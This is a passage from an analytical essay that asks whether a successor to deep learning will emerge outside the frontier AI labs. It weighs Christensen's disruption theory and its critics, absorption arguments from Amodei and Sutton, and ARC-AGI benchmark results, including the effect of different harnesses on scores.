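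Some methods gain more over their predecessors as scale increases, so a laboratory with a larger budget is less likely to miss them. Forethought points out that even a badly built transformer would obviously beat an LSTM today, because it might be 100 times more efficient than the LSTM, compared with 1,000 times for a good one. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers may be another example, since it rewards a model's successes and a model too weak to succeed has little to learn from. Forethought thinks this method probably does benefit more from scale, but says there is no conclusive evidence.

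The same curves can also work against a challenger. A challenger with the flatter curve wins at a million units, which is enough for an exciting paper, but loses at a trillion. The preparation of training data may be a real example. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a paper cited by Forethought, claims that removing poor text helps when computation is scarce but that with enough computation it is best to filter nothing. A laboratory that has watched many small successes fade in this way has good reason to doubt the next one, but the same doubt could easily lead it to reject a method with a steeper curve.

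### If language models stop improving

Scott Alexander accepts much of the argument that a successor will come from outside the largest laboratories. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he says that frontier laboratories won't risk pursuing new paradigms while language models still turn more computation into better results. If that stops, he expects a few months of confusion while the laboratories try proposals they already have, followed by progress at the old rate. The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, but he thinks most of that time went into scaling up, and a new method could use existing data centers.

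"A few months" looks optimistic. The right proposal would have to exist already, be developed enough to test, and run well on chips that the laboratories bought for language models. It would also need tuning. Gundlach and colleagues note that researchers took many years to work out how best to scale transformers, and that another architecture might need similar effort. A laboratory that gave each idea a few weeks could reject the right one because its settings were wrong.

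Alexander also estimates how soon a new paradigm might arrive, using Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. One common way to write it is

chance of ending within *t* years = *t* ÷ (age + *t*).

The chance is one half when *t* equals the age, and one quarter when *t* is a third of the age. Transformers are nine years old, so the formula gives a 25 percent chance of an equally important advance within three years. Alexander dates modern deep learning from 2010, which gives a 25 percent chance of something equally important within about five years. He thinks it could happen sooner because the number of AI researchers has grown fast.

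These numbers depend heavily on which technology counts as the one to replace. Alexander's own timeline puts the multilayer network in 1967. If a successor had to replace that, the formula would give a 25 percent chance only after about twenty years. He also expects human-level AI to use neural networks and probably deep learning. The paradigm he has in mind could easily be a change within deep learning, in which case the laboratories could find it without finding a successor to deep learning.

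He expects progress to speed up further once AI systems can contribute to research. This would especially help the laboratories, which get first use of their best models and have the chips to run many copies. AI agents could do the tedious work of looking for crossing curves by testing hundreds of neglected methods at several sizes, with proper tuning. They would also weaken the economic case for expecting a successor to come from the margins. A researcher like Tworek had to compete with the language-model team for computing power and colleagues' time. If agents supplied most of the labor, a small test of an unfashionable idea would cost little more than the chips it ran on.

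Byrnes doubts that language models will find the new paradigm. He expects them to help with the search the way Google does, or PyTorch, a software package for building neural networks. Startups can rent many of the same models, so the laboratories would have an advantage mainly in unreleased models and in computation for experiments. The laboratories' claims about how much of their research AI already does can't establish whether language models will find the new paradigm, because the figures are self-reported and a system could write most of a company's code without proposing a new way to learn.

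### What would count against this view

Alexander's argument would be in doubt if language models stalled and the laboratories went for years without finding a replacement. There would be more direct evidence against it if a small company used a new method to do something the leading models couldn't and published the details, but no laboratory had matched it a year or two later. According to the performance effect, a laboratory would quickly overtake such a company once it knew the method.

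Evidence could also come earlier, from small experiments. Suppose several groups tested a method outside deep learning and found that its disadvantage shrank steadily as they increased computation a thousandfold. If the laboratories knew of this result but didn't test the method at larger scales, they would be repeating Seagate's mistake, or at least taking the same risk.

An acquisition would be harder to judge. If Google bought a startup a few months before the startup's method overtook deep learning, a frontier laboratory would have got there first, but the method would have survived until then because people outside the laboratories had funded it.

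## The case that deep learning will absorb its rivals

Google might not need to buy the startup if its own researchers could build the useful part of the new method into a network trained by gradient descent. Deep learning would then benefit from the method and have no successor. Something like this happened to reinforcement learning, which developed as a separate field, often without neural networks. AI laboratories now use it to train language models to reason. People who hold the absorption view expect the same to happen to other good ideas.

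Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, believes something close to this. In 2017 he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", and in February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *We are near the end of the exponential*, that he had seen little evidence against it. He thinks clever new techniques matter much less than seven other things: computing power, the amount of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that keeps working at any scale, and two conditions that keep the arithmetic stable. He thinks reinforcement learning follows the same pattern. Each tenfold increase in training time adds about the same number of points to scores on mathematics contests.

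Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, drew a similar conclusion from 70 years of AI research in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Researchers kept building their own knowledge of a subject into their programs, which helped for a while, but these programs eventually lost to general methods that made better use of growing computing power. One of his examples is the program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by massive search, with little learning. Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit. Deep learning is only the latest winner in his account, so the essay could equally support a prediction that a more scalable method will replace it.

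In September 2025 Sutton himself told Patel, in *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, that language models depend on human text and that he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Patel suggested that a language model could be the starting point for such learning. Sutton agreed this was possible in principle, but said researchers who start from human knowledge have always become locked into it. Today's reasoning models are some evidence for Patel's suggestion, because developers first train them to imitate text and then train them further by trial and error.

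### Broad functions, borrowed tools and equal scores

The mathematical argument for absorption dates from around 1989, when several researchers proved versions of the universal approximation theorem. Take any continuous function *f* on a bounded range of inputs and any tolerance *ε* above zero. A network with one layer of enough units between input and output then has some setting of its weights for which

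|*f*(*x*) − network(*x*)| < *ε* for every input *x* in the range.

The output of a common kind of unit stays at zero up to a threshold and then rises in a straight line, so each unit can add one bend to the network's output. Ten straight pieces of equal width approximate the curve *x*² between 0 and 1 to within 0.0025, and a hundred to within 0.000025.

The universal approximation theorem makes it hard to argue that a task is beyond neural networks in principle because it involves, say, logic or physics. But the theorem only establishes that good weights exist. Gradient descent might not find them, or might need too many examples, and the network might have to be impossibly large. Dividing the range of each of 100 inputs into ten parts gives 10¹⁰⁰ cells, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Practical networks avoid having to fit each cell separately by exploiting regularities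 in the data, and only experiments can establish how well they do so. Polynomials and decision trees can also approximate any continuous function on a bounded range, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer deep learning to them.

A second argument is that a language model can use a rival method as a tool. It can write a problem in the form that a solver accepts, run the solver and read the answer, much as AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's mathematics system, works with a proof checker. The solver's makers would then supply the laboratories. The argument's strength depends on what the tool does. When the tool is a calculator or proof checker, the network still does the learning. If the tool were itself a general learner and solved most of the problem, the language model would be little more than its user interface, and deep learning would have a successor.

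RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba, which process text more like older recurrent networks than like transformers, have roughly matched transformers' results without clearly surpassing them. One reader of Byrnes's essay took this parity as a sign that all these designs share a bottleneck and that most improvement comes from scale. If so, a new design would offer little that more computation and data would not.

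Another reader replied that the shared bottleneck could be a property of the whole approach. RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba are all many-layered networks trained by gradient descent, mostly to predict the next fragment of similar text. Their scores could be similar because they are all close to the best possible with that text, or because they share a weakness. Comparing them with one another can't settle which, so researchers would have to see whether a very different kind of learner did much better with the same data.

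Designs with nearly equal scores can also differ substantially in how much computation they need. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that 1.9 of a language model's error is unavoidable. If two designs have remaining errors of 0.70 and 0.77, their total errors are 2.60 and 2.67, less than 3 percent apart. But on the curve fitted to the modern transformer, reducing the remaining error from 0.77 to 0.70 takes about 2.8 times as much computation (1.1^(1/0.093)). The same experiments found a far larger difference between the transformer and the original LSTM, so architecture has mattered in the past. Scores are also close partly because researchers rarely promote a design that does much worse than the transformer.

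### The ARC puzzles

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small colored grids, before and after some change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules differ from puzzle to puzzle, so memorized answers help little. Chollet thought that deep learning mostly recalls and blends patterns from its training data, and he expected progress to require something more, such as searching through short computer programs.

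People find the puzzles fairly easy. Two testers scored 97 and 98 percent on the private puzzles of the first version, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The second version came out in 2025 with harder puzzles, though at least two members of the public had solved each one. The third, from March 2026, consists of games without instructions, so the player has to act to find out what the objects are, how they behave and what counts as winning. A score of 100 percent means finishing every level in no more actions than the human baseline.

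| Version | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | GPT-4o | about 5% |
| | December 2024 | o3, preview version | 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computation |
| | 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | reasoning models at launch | single digits |
| | February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | best model at launch | 0.51% |
| | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
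| | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

Chollet was right that making models bigger would not be enough. Models that answer without first reasoning still did badly on the first version of his ARC puzzles in March 2026, and scores rose with reasoning models such as o3. Reasoning was new, but developers added it by training the same kind of network with more gradient descent, so the puzzles did not force the field out of deep learning.

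The last two rows of the table show the same model on the same day with two different harnesses, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it saves, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. It relies on features OpenAI designed for its own models, so the Standard score is fairer to compare with other companies' results. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which appears in a Chinese weekly ranking, IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), so the September scores may no longer be the best.

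OpenAI had complained about the standard test in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels once it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense its history. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize also found a large effect in its own test of Astra.

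Some of the gains closely fit the argument about tools. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models write each game's rules as a program. Their system, Schema, tests the program against what has happened so far, corrects it, and uses it to plan moves. Without any change to the models' weights, it scored 99 percent with two of Anthropic's models and 95 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol. The developers reported these figures themselves, on public games, and they reran low-scoring games with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result. Even so, the method is quite like the program search Chollet had in mind, with a neural network writing the programs. ARC Prize noticed something similar in Astra, which described the games as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning.

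### Little data and fixed weights

Within a single game, Astra learns very efficiently. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels, and Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports an average reduction of 51.7 percent. But ARC-AGI-3 scores measure only what happens in the game. Astra had already trained on far more text than any person could read, and its developers may also have trained it on similar games. A high score therefore does little to address the concern of Flapping Airplanes' founders, who want a model that needs less training data to become capable.

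Amodei acknowledged to Patel that models train on trillions of text fragments while humans never see trillions of words, and he called this a real puzzle that probably doesn't matter. He thinks the gap exists because a model starts from random weights, whereas evolution has already shaped a newborn's brain. On this view, training is something between evolution and a person's own learning, and a trained model can learn quickly from whatever is in its context window. Patel asked why, if models can learn on the fly, companies pay for practice environments that teach them to use Slack and other ordinary software. Amodei answered that the environments are meant to give models enough variety to generalize, as the move from narrow collections of text to the wider web did for GPT-2.

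Some evidence suggests that neural networks can learn from very little data. CompressARC, which trains a network on only the puzzle it is trying to solve, scored about 20 to 34 percent on the first version of the ARC-AGI test, according to ARC Prize, but only about 4 percent on the second.

Learning after deployment is a separate problem. Astra keeps what it works out during a game in its notes and context, and its weights stay the same. The 37-point difference between the two harnesses suggests that memory was a serious obstacle that engineers could largely remove with ordinary software, at least for the length of a game. Byrnes has months or years of work in mind, and an office or a laboratory also changes in ways that a closed puzzle does not. We can't tell from ARC-AGI-3 scores whether notes would still be enough there.

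### Whether anything could refute the view

A critic might say that the absorption view can't be refuted, because its supporters will call any winning method "deep learning". This could easily happen with Oak Lab, Sutton's new company, which aims to build systems that keep learning from experience. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed describe their plans in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* (2026). Simply updating a language model on one new example at a time damages what it already knows, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton and Javed would give every weight its own step size, which the system would also learn. Most step sizes would be tiny, so a new example would mainly change the few weights where change is useful.

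Their algorithm, continual backprop, also keeps adding units with random weights, and backpropagation then determines which of them help. The random additions don't follow a gradient, but the rest of the training does. Under the definition used here, this would be a change within deep learning, and Sutton calls the aim "continual deep learning". Javed says that a developer could not apply these algorithms to an existing model and would have to train a new one from scratch. If Oak Lab succeeded, today's language models would therefore be a dead end, as Sutton says, but deep learning would survive.

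Amodei's hypothesis is harder to test than the absorption view, and it could be true even if that view is false. His seven factors don't include gradient descent or a network of many layers. If an enormous network trained by a local rule like the one in living brains took over from language models, he could fairly say that computation and data had again been decisive, even though deep learning had been replaced.

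With a fixed definition, the view can be refuted. A system would refute it by doing most of what the leading language models do, at a similar cost, and continuing to do so after its developers removed every many-layered network trained by gradient descent. Schema would fail this test because it needs a language model to write its programs. A system designed by language models could pass, as long as it no longer needed them to run or learn.

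## How well the theory fits its own cases and predicts new ones

The idea that a successor to deep learning will start at the margins is plausible largely because of Christensen's examples. He and Raynor described dozens of industries in which a modest product overtook the leaders' products. Other researchers have since re-examined those industries, looked for the same pattern among technologies Christensen didn't choose, and compared some of his predictions with what happened.

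### The 77 cases

For their article in MIT Sloan Management Review, King and Baatartogtokh took all their cases from *The Innovator's Dilemma* and *The Innovator's Solution*. They interviewed at least one expert on each case, such as a historian of the industry or a business professor. They didn't mention disruptive innovation until the end of each interview, because they wanted to hear about the industry before the expert started fitting it to a theory. They then checked each case for four elements.

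| Element | Cases (of 77) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbents were already improving their products | 53 | 69% |
| The improvements overshot customers' needs | 17 | 22% |
| Incumbents were able to respond | 47 | 61% |
| Incumbents floundered | 48 | 62% |
| All four together | 7 | 9% |

"Floundered" meant that the incumbents lost a significant share of their market. If two experts on a case disagreed, King and Baatartogtokh counted the element as present. Even with this rule, few cases besides Salesforce.com, QuickBooks and Amazon fitted well. If the four elements were independent, we would expect four or five of the 77 cases to have all four by chance (77 × 0.69 × 0.22 × 0.61 × 0.62). Seven did, which is not much more, so there is little sign here that the elements tend to occur together.

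Overshoot was the rarest element, even in computing, where King and Baatartogtokh had expected to find plenty of it. Office networks, for example, got faster very quickly, but customers kept finding uses for the extra speed. A doctor who knew the business side of medicine couldn't see what overshoot would mean for surgery before endoscopy, asking, "too little risk of death?"

However, the survey asked whether improvement had exceeded what "most customers could absorb". An entrant can gain a foothold with far fewer customers than that, so an expert could truthfully answer no about a market that offered one. The figure of 17 therefore probably understates the number of openings for an entrant, but it is evidence against Christensen and Raynor's claim that improvement "almost always" outruns what customers can use.

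Meatpacking shows another way a case could fail to fit the theory. Christensen and Raynor wrote that Swift and Armour disrupted local slaughterhouses in the 1880s by building huge central plants and shipping beef in refrigerated railcars. Two people who had written books on the industry told King and Baatartogtokh that local butchers had not been on any path of improvement, since their tools and methods had stayed the same for decades. The big plants won because the Civil War had created a mass market for beef, railroads let a plant near a hub supply a whole region, and townspeople wanted the local slaughterhouses closed. Much later, when Swift and Armour were the incumbents, they dismissed boxed beef, partly because they had failed with frozen beef. That episode fits Christensen's account of a misjudged threat much better.

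Low-cost airlines are harder to classify. Until 1978, regulation kept American airlines from competing on price. After that, the established carriers could see how Southwest made money, but copying it would have taken different aircraft, new workers, other airports and other gates. An industry expert objected that Christensen attributes the barrier to how managers think, when in this case it was structural. He thought an incumbent in that position should adapt a little and keep its business model.

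King and Baatartogtokh also found ordinary explanations for many of the failures. Old steel companies could no longer pay their pension and health costs once foreign competition arrived. In at least 40 percent of the cases, changing conditions had increased the advantages of size. In at least 30 percent, a new opportunity such as the interstate highway or the internet drew in so many entrants that one of them was likely to find the best business model. If 5 incumbents and 95 entrants each have the same chance of finding it, an entrant will win 95 percent of the time, even if no incumbent neglected anything. A startup could find a successor to deep learning the same way, although the chances are far from equal if the search takes a lot of computing power.

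### Replies to the survey

The journal's next issue carried several responses. In *Debating Disruptive Innovation* (Vázquez Sampere, Bienenstock and Zuckerman), Juan Pablo Vázquez Sampere of IE Business School objected that the theory has more than four elements, that 79 experts are too few for 77 industries, and that more than 40 academic articles had already tested or challenged the theory. He has a point about the experts, because with roughly one per case, a verdict often rests on one person's memory and judgment. We can conclude little from the number of articles without knowing their results, and King and Baatartogtokh had written that the few published quantitative tests failed to confirm the theory.

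Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, offered a more useful correction in *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption*, published on Digitopoly. He argued that the first element is a condition for applying the theory, so the 24 cases without it should be excluded. He considered overshoot secondary, because a firm can serve its present customers exactly as well as they want and still get into trouble. He would then ask in how many of the remaining 53 cases the incumbent never recovered, which is a stricter test than whether it floundered.

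The four totals are not enough to answer Gans's question. If 53 cases had improving incumbents and 48 had floundering ones, then anywhere from 24 to 48 cases could have had both, which is 45 to 91 percent of the 53 he would keep. The theory looks mediocre at 45 percent and impressive at 91, and his tougher standard would lower the figure by an unknown amount.

King's co-author replied beneath the post that overshoot can't be a side issue, since Christensen and Raynor used it to explain why incumbents leave an opening for entrants. Both men may be right about different versions of the theory. In Stratechery's *Critiquing Disruption Theory*, the analyst Ben Thompson treats Christensen's work as two theories. The original, drawn from disk drives, concerns new markets. Overshoot is essential at the low end, where an entrant has to win over people who already own something better. It matters much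 less in a new market, at least until the entrant starts to move upmarket.

The co-author's other argument, which is harder to answer, is that Christensen and Raynor picked these 77 cases as illustrations, so the survey tested the theory on about the most favorable sample possible. Incumbents floundered in 62 percent of the cases, but we should expect a lower rate among cases that weren't chosen to illustrate the theory.

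### Thirty-six technologies in seven markets

Sood and Tellis (2011), in *Demystifying Disruption*, avoided that kind of selection by including every technology that firms had ever sold in seven markets (lighting, data transfer, computer memory, printers, monitors, music recording and painkillers). They followed the resulting 36 technologies for about 50 years on average. They define a technology as a platform with its own scientific principle, so incandescent and fluorescent lamps are separate technologies, while large and compact fluorescent lamps are the same one.

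For each market, they took the measure that mattered most to mainstream customers, such as light per watt for lamps or dots per square inch for printers. When a new technology goes on sale, it makes a "lower attack" if it scores worse on this measure than the best existing technology and an "upper attack" if it scores better, regardless of how the attack ends. It disrupts firms if a company that sells it goes on to gain a larger market share than the biggest company selling the old leading technology.

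The detailed results are in an earlier working paper, Sood and Tellis (2010). Its percentages work out to the following counts.

| How the technology entered | Technologies | Later disrupted the leading firm |
|---|---|---|
| Worse, launched by an entrant | 8 | 2 |
| Worse, launched by an incumbent | 9 | 3 |
| Better, launched by an entrant | 11 | 1 |
| Better, launched by an incumbent | 8 | 2 |

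Christensen had written that entrants led the industry in every instance of a disruptive technology. In this sample, however, incumbents launched slightly more than half of the 17 technologies that started out worse. Only two of the 17 cost less than the technology they challenged. The full pattern the theory describes, in which an entrant introduces an inferior technology and then beats the market leader, occurred twice.

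Sood and Tellis also concluded, from a statistical model, that starting out worse makes a technology less likely to disrupt firms. The raw counts point the other way, since 5 of the 17 technologies that started worse disrupted firms, compared with 3 of the 19 that started better. The model adjusts for price, the size and type of the launching firm, and how fast the technology improved, but eight disruptions are very few for estimating so many effects. The raw counts are also too small to establish the opposite. An inferior start by itself therefore seems to be weak evidence about whether the leader will fall.

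Two features of the study make disruption look rarer than it is. First, its lighting data stop in 2000. RCA, an entrant, had introduced LED lamps in 1971 as a lower attack. They had disrupted nobody by 2000, but have since replaced incandescent bulbs in much of the world. Second, every drive in Christensen's disk-drive study stored data magnetically, so the study's definition treats them all as the same technology, and none of his main examples could count. For a successor to deep learning, this broader definition is arguably the better match, because such a method would rest on a different principle rather than just being a smaller version of the old one.

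Few of the 36 technologies improved along the kind of smooth line Christensen drew. Gas-discharge lighting stagnated for nearly twenty years while a rival technology overtook it, then improved sharply and retook the lead. Extending either technology's line during those years would have given a wrong forecast. The firm that first introduces a technology may also not benefit from it. Optel introduced liquid-crystal displays, but Samsung used them to become the market leader.

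Sood and Tellis tested their model by leaving out each technology in turn and using the other 35 to predict whether it would disrupt firms. Using only facts known at launch, the model correctly identified 63 percent of the technologies that disrupted firms and 71 percent of those that did not. That amounts to about five correct warnings and eight false alarms. The model did better than guessing, but most of its warnings were wrong.

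### Seagate's survival and the price of competing with oneself

Jill Lepore, a historian at Harvard, attacked the original evidence in a New Yorker essay, *The Disruption Machine* (2014). According to Electronic Design's *Lepore challenges 'The Innovator's Dilemma,' Christensen responds*, her main charge was that Christensen had hand-picked cases that don't support his point. She found facts that complicate his account of each of his four main industries, which Slate (2014) lists as disk drives, mechanical excavators, department stores and steel. The most awkward is that Seagate, his model example of a disrupted company, was still a leading maker of disk drives decades later. In 1996 it bought Conner Peripherals, the company that had beaten it to the 3.5-inch market.

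Christensen called the essay "a criminal act of dishonesty", according to Business Insider's *Clayton Christensen*. Raynor responded in Deloitte's *Of waves and ripples* that people had questioned the theory and tested its limits for years, and that it had matured as a result. Neither remark deals with Seagate. A better defense would be that Christensen was right about the drives but overestimated how lasting the damage would be. Seagate did turn down the 3.5-inch drive and lose the lead for a time, but a disk-drive researcher told King and Baatartogtokh that Seagate and its competitors responded effectively to most threats of this kind. A frontier laboratory that dismissed a new method might recover in the same way.

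Mitsuru Igami, an economist at Yale, studied the same industry to find out why incumbents are slow. In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (2017) he estimated how much of their delay comes from cannibalization, which is the loss of a firm's old sales to its own new product. The two kinds of firm face different sums:

incumbent's gain = value of selling both drives − value of selling only the old one − cost of the change

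entrant's gain = value of selling the new drive − cost of entry.

Suppose a new drive would earn $12 million but take $8 million from an incumbent's old drives, so the incumbent would gain only $4 million. If developing the drive costs an entrant $6 million and the more experienced incumbent $5 million, the entrant should go ahead and the incumbent should wait. But the incumbent has a strong reason to move first if it expects entrants to take those old sales anyway, because it would then lose the $8 million whatever it does. Economists call this motive preemption.

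In a draft of the study, Igami (2013) measured these forces using annual trade reports on the makers of 5.25-inch and 3.5-inch drives from 1981 to 1998. He first estimated how readily buyers switched between the two sizes, then how much profit each kind of firm made, and then the innovation costs that would best explain who adopted the new drive and when. Finally, he reran the model with incumbents that ignored how the new drive would reduce sales of their old one. In the published version, cannibalization explains at least 57 percent of the gap in innovation between incumbents and entrants. It outweighed both the incumbents' lower costs and their strong motive to preempt rivals.

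Igami's result supports the pattern Christensen described, in that incumbents in this industry were reluctant to change. Across four changes of drive size, only about half of them ever made the next size, and those that did were roughly two years behind the entrants. But the result attributes much of this reluctance to self-interest rather than to organizations' narrow outlook. The estimate also depends on the model's assumptions. In the draft, every firm correctly foresees demand and production costs, which rules out the mistaken sales forecasts that were a large part of Christensen's explanation.

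### Predictions made in advance

Explaining old cases is easier than predicting new ones, and several of Christensen's predictions turned out wrong. In 1995 he and Bower warned that disk-drive makers were ignoring 1.8-inch drives in an "eerily familiar" way, and that newcomers would displace companies that stuck with 2.5 inches. When Gary Marks, a vice president at Conner, disagreed in public, they answered that he was making "exactly the mistake we warn against". By 2015, as King and Baatartogtokh point out, 2.5-inch and 3.5-inch drives dominated the industry and nobody still made the 1.8-inch size. The small drives had found a foothold in Apple's early iPods, but they never moved up from it, and flash memory eventually replaced them there too.

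In 2003 Christensen and Raynor predicted that ultrasound would disrupt radiation-based medical imaging. Ultrasound was cheap and simple but produced worse images, so it seemed to fit the theory well. But X-ray tomography improved quickly, magnetic resonance imaging followed, and ultrasound ended up mainly in specialized uses such as prenatal care. In 2014 the head of imaging at a large American hospital said ultrasound had "no chance" of displacing radiation in the foreseeable future.

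Customers' needs can also grow because products get better, which makes any forecast that treats needs and performance as independent unreliable. For example, the estimate that a 5.25-inch drive would take seven and a half years to make up a fourfold shortfall is based on needs growing by 25 percent a year. If better drives encouraged customers to store more, and needs grew by 40 percent a year, it would take about 20 years.

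The prediction for the iPhone was wrong in the opposite direction. Christensen said in 2007 that it wouldn't succeed. It was better than existing phones and cost more, so by his theory it was a sustaining innovation from a newcomer, and the established phone makers should have won. Instead, it displaced Nokia and BlackBerry, and Cambridge Judge Business School lists it among the cases that make scholars doubt how widely the theory applies.

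One startup, the subject of a teaching case Christensen co-wrote, built its strategy on the theory and failed. It had an idea for a camera as thin as a credit card and hoped that the big manufacturers would ignore such a modest product. But an established competitor noticed the camera, brought out a better one, and drove the startup out of the market.

We can't calculate a success rate from these failures, because critics collected them and nobody has compared them with a full list of Christensen's predictions. Raynor tested the theory more systematically in *The Innovator's Manifesto* (2011). He had business students read about ventures that Intel had funded and guess which had survived, and he reported that they guessed better after learning the theory. This is some evidence that the theory helps people judge a business plan. But the people running the experiments already knew the ventures'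 fates, and a new business can survive for years without displacing anyone. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether the theory can identify the next dominant technology.

### Disruptive only in hindsight

Some critics argue that the theory can't fail a test. If a "disruptive technology" is one that disrupts incumbents, then the claim that disruptive technologies disrupt incumbents is true by definition. Sood and Tellis trace this complaint through several earlier papers, one of which says that such technologies "can be revealed as being disruptive only in hindsight". The usual definition is open to this complaint because a product counts as a disruptive innovation only once it has improved enough to take the mainstream market.

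Christensen and colleagues defended the theory in 2018 by describing how it had changed in response to cases that didn't fit. They now hold that an innovation can be disruptive for one company and sustaining for another, depending on how each makes money. The internet, for example, was a sustaining innovation for mail-order retailers, who could use it to do more of what they already did, but a disruptive one for shops, because it didn't help with their costs or routines.

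They also report that managers who see an innovation as a threat put more resources into it than managers who see it as an opportunity. This was an anomaly for the early theory, which held that incumbents underfund such projects. But even when companies funded the innovation, other habits often stopped them from adopting it. If the same is true of AI laboratories, a generous research budget for alternatives to deep learning would protect them less than it appears to.

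The relative definition partly answers the charge of circularity, because an analyst can look at how a company earns its revenue and decide in advance whether a given product would help or hurt it. Sood and Tellis's definition of a lower attack can also be applied in advance. But the relative definition also makes it easier to rescue a failed prediction by changing who was supposedly disrupted. In 2015 Christensen, Raynor and a colleague conceded in Harvard Business Review that the iPhone had been a sustaining innovation among smartphones, and argued that its later growth came from disrupting the laptop as the main way to get online, which may well be true but isn't what Christensen had predicted.

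Scholars still haven't agreed on a definition of disruptive innovation. Konno (2026) closely examines 149 documents, lists unresolved issues, and proposes another definition and framework. Anyone testing a prediction about deep learning therefore has to say beforehand which companies are the incumbents, what their customers are paying for, and roughly how much time the challenger has to succeed.

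### From forecast to checklist

The theory is of only limited use for forecasting. Sood and Tellis found two successes among eight inferior technologies launched by entrants. That suggests a base rate of one in four, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 65 percent. All eight had also reached the market, which no successor to deep learning has done. This evidence makes disruption from the margins a serious possibility, but gives no good reason to consider it the most likely one.

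King and Baatartogtokh recommend treating the theory as a warning. It is more useful still as a list of conditions that people can check while the outcome is open:

- The challenger does worse on what the leaders' customers pay for, and better on something that another group will pay for now. If it is simply better, the theory favors the incumbents, although the iPhone is a reason not to rely on that.
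- That other group exists. Its members either have no product, or have one that does more than they need. The second possibility needs evidence from the particular group, because experts found overshoot in so few of the 77 cases.
- The challenger is improving faster than mainstream needs are growing, and the incumbents' own product isn't pulling those needs upward. Ultrasound failed here.
- The incumbents could respond but have a reason not to, such as thin margins, a tiny market or the loss of their own sales. Generative AI may often fail this condition as a product, because, as researchers at Cambridge Judge Business School note, incumbents can bundle it into software that their customers already have.
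- The reason lasts long enough for the challenger to catch up. *Disruptive Timing*, a theoretical study in Management Science, shows that an entrant can sometimes delay the incumbent's response, or deter it altogether, by choosing when to enter. The credit-card camera met most of the other conditions, but its competitor responded almost as soon as it saw the product.

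## Whether a theory about firms applies to research methods

Christensen wanted to explain why good companies lose their markets. Deep learning is a method, and what happens to it can differ from what happens to the companies that use it. OpenAI could abandon deep learning and keep all its subscribers, or it could lose them to a startup that trains ordinary transformers more cheaply.

Vaishnav (2008), in *Does Technology Disruption Always Mean Industry Disruption?*, compared the leading firms of 2000 and 2007 in industries where a cheaper and initially inferior technology had arrived. By 2007 open-source software had spread, but Microsoft was still the largest software supplier, and Windows had about 90 percent of the operating system market. Phone companies adopted public WiFi themselves, and incumbents such as AT&T and T-Mobile owned about 20,000 of America's 65,000 hotspots. Vaishnav left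 a third case, internet calling, undecided. Seven years is also a short time for this test.

Since methods and leading firms can change separately, there are four possible outcomes:

| | Leading firms stay | Leading firms change |
|---|---|---|
| Method stays | Operating systems, 2000–2007: open-source rivals barely dented Windows | Chip-printing machines, 1965–1986: the basic optics stayed, but newcomers took the lead four times |
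| Method changes | Medical imaging, 1970s: EMI invented the CT scanner, but GE, an established equipment maker, won the market | Electronics, 1950s onward: transistors replaced vacuum tubes, and new firms replaced the leaders |

People who expect a successor to come from the margins are predicting something like the transistor, while those who expect the laboratories to develop it first are predicting something like the CT scanner. If deep learning absorbs its rivals, the method will remain, but the leading firms could still change, as they did in chip-printing machines. In that case, Christensen's theory could be right about OpenAI without applying to a successor to deep learning.

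### Customers, margins, resources and footholds

Disk-drive makers depended on computer makers, who could refuse a drive that didn't suit them. But few people would refuse a chatbot because of how its developer trained it, so customers have no reason to press a laboratory to keep an old method once a new one works as well. Until then, the new method has to satisfy the laboratory's own product teams, who may be as conservative as any customer.

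The Christensen Institute, a think tank that applies Christensen's theory, gives the example of Digital Equipment Corporation, a leading computer maker of the 1980s. Digital knew how to build a personal computer, but its customers expected powerful machines, its sales force dealt with large companies, and its investors wanted returns that personal computers couldn't yet provide. All these obstacles came from having to sell the new product. A laboratory can work on a new learning rule for years without selling it, so mainly the pressure from investors applies to a laboratory.

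For a laboratory, the nearest equivalent of a profit margin is the improvement it gets from each hour of computing. Christensen's department store did best by giving floor space to cosmetics, and a laboratory may do best by giving chips to its next language model. But the store knew roughly what it would earn from hardware and toys, while an experiment may be worth nothing or more than the whole existing business. Experiments can also be small enough that a company with 100,000 chips gives up only a thousandth of them by lending a researcher 100, so it could support several experiments that are unlikely to succeed.

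Christensen's account of how companies allocate resources applies more directly, as Tworek's trouble getting computing power at OpenAI suggests. *What actually determines AI's impact on humanity?* (Arnett, 2026) examines how funders, customers and competitors push the main AI companies toward speed and scale. Arnett is concerned with the risks of AI, but the same pressures would draw chips away from a method that might take five years to produce results.

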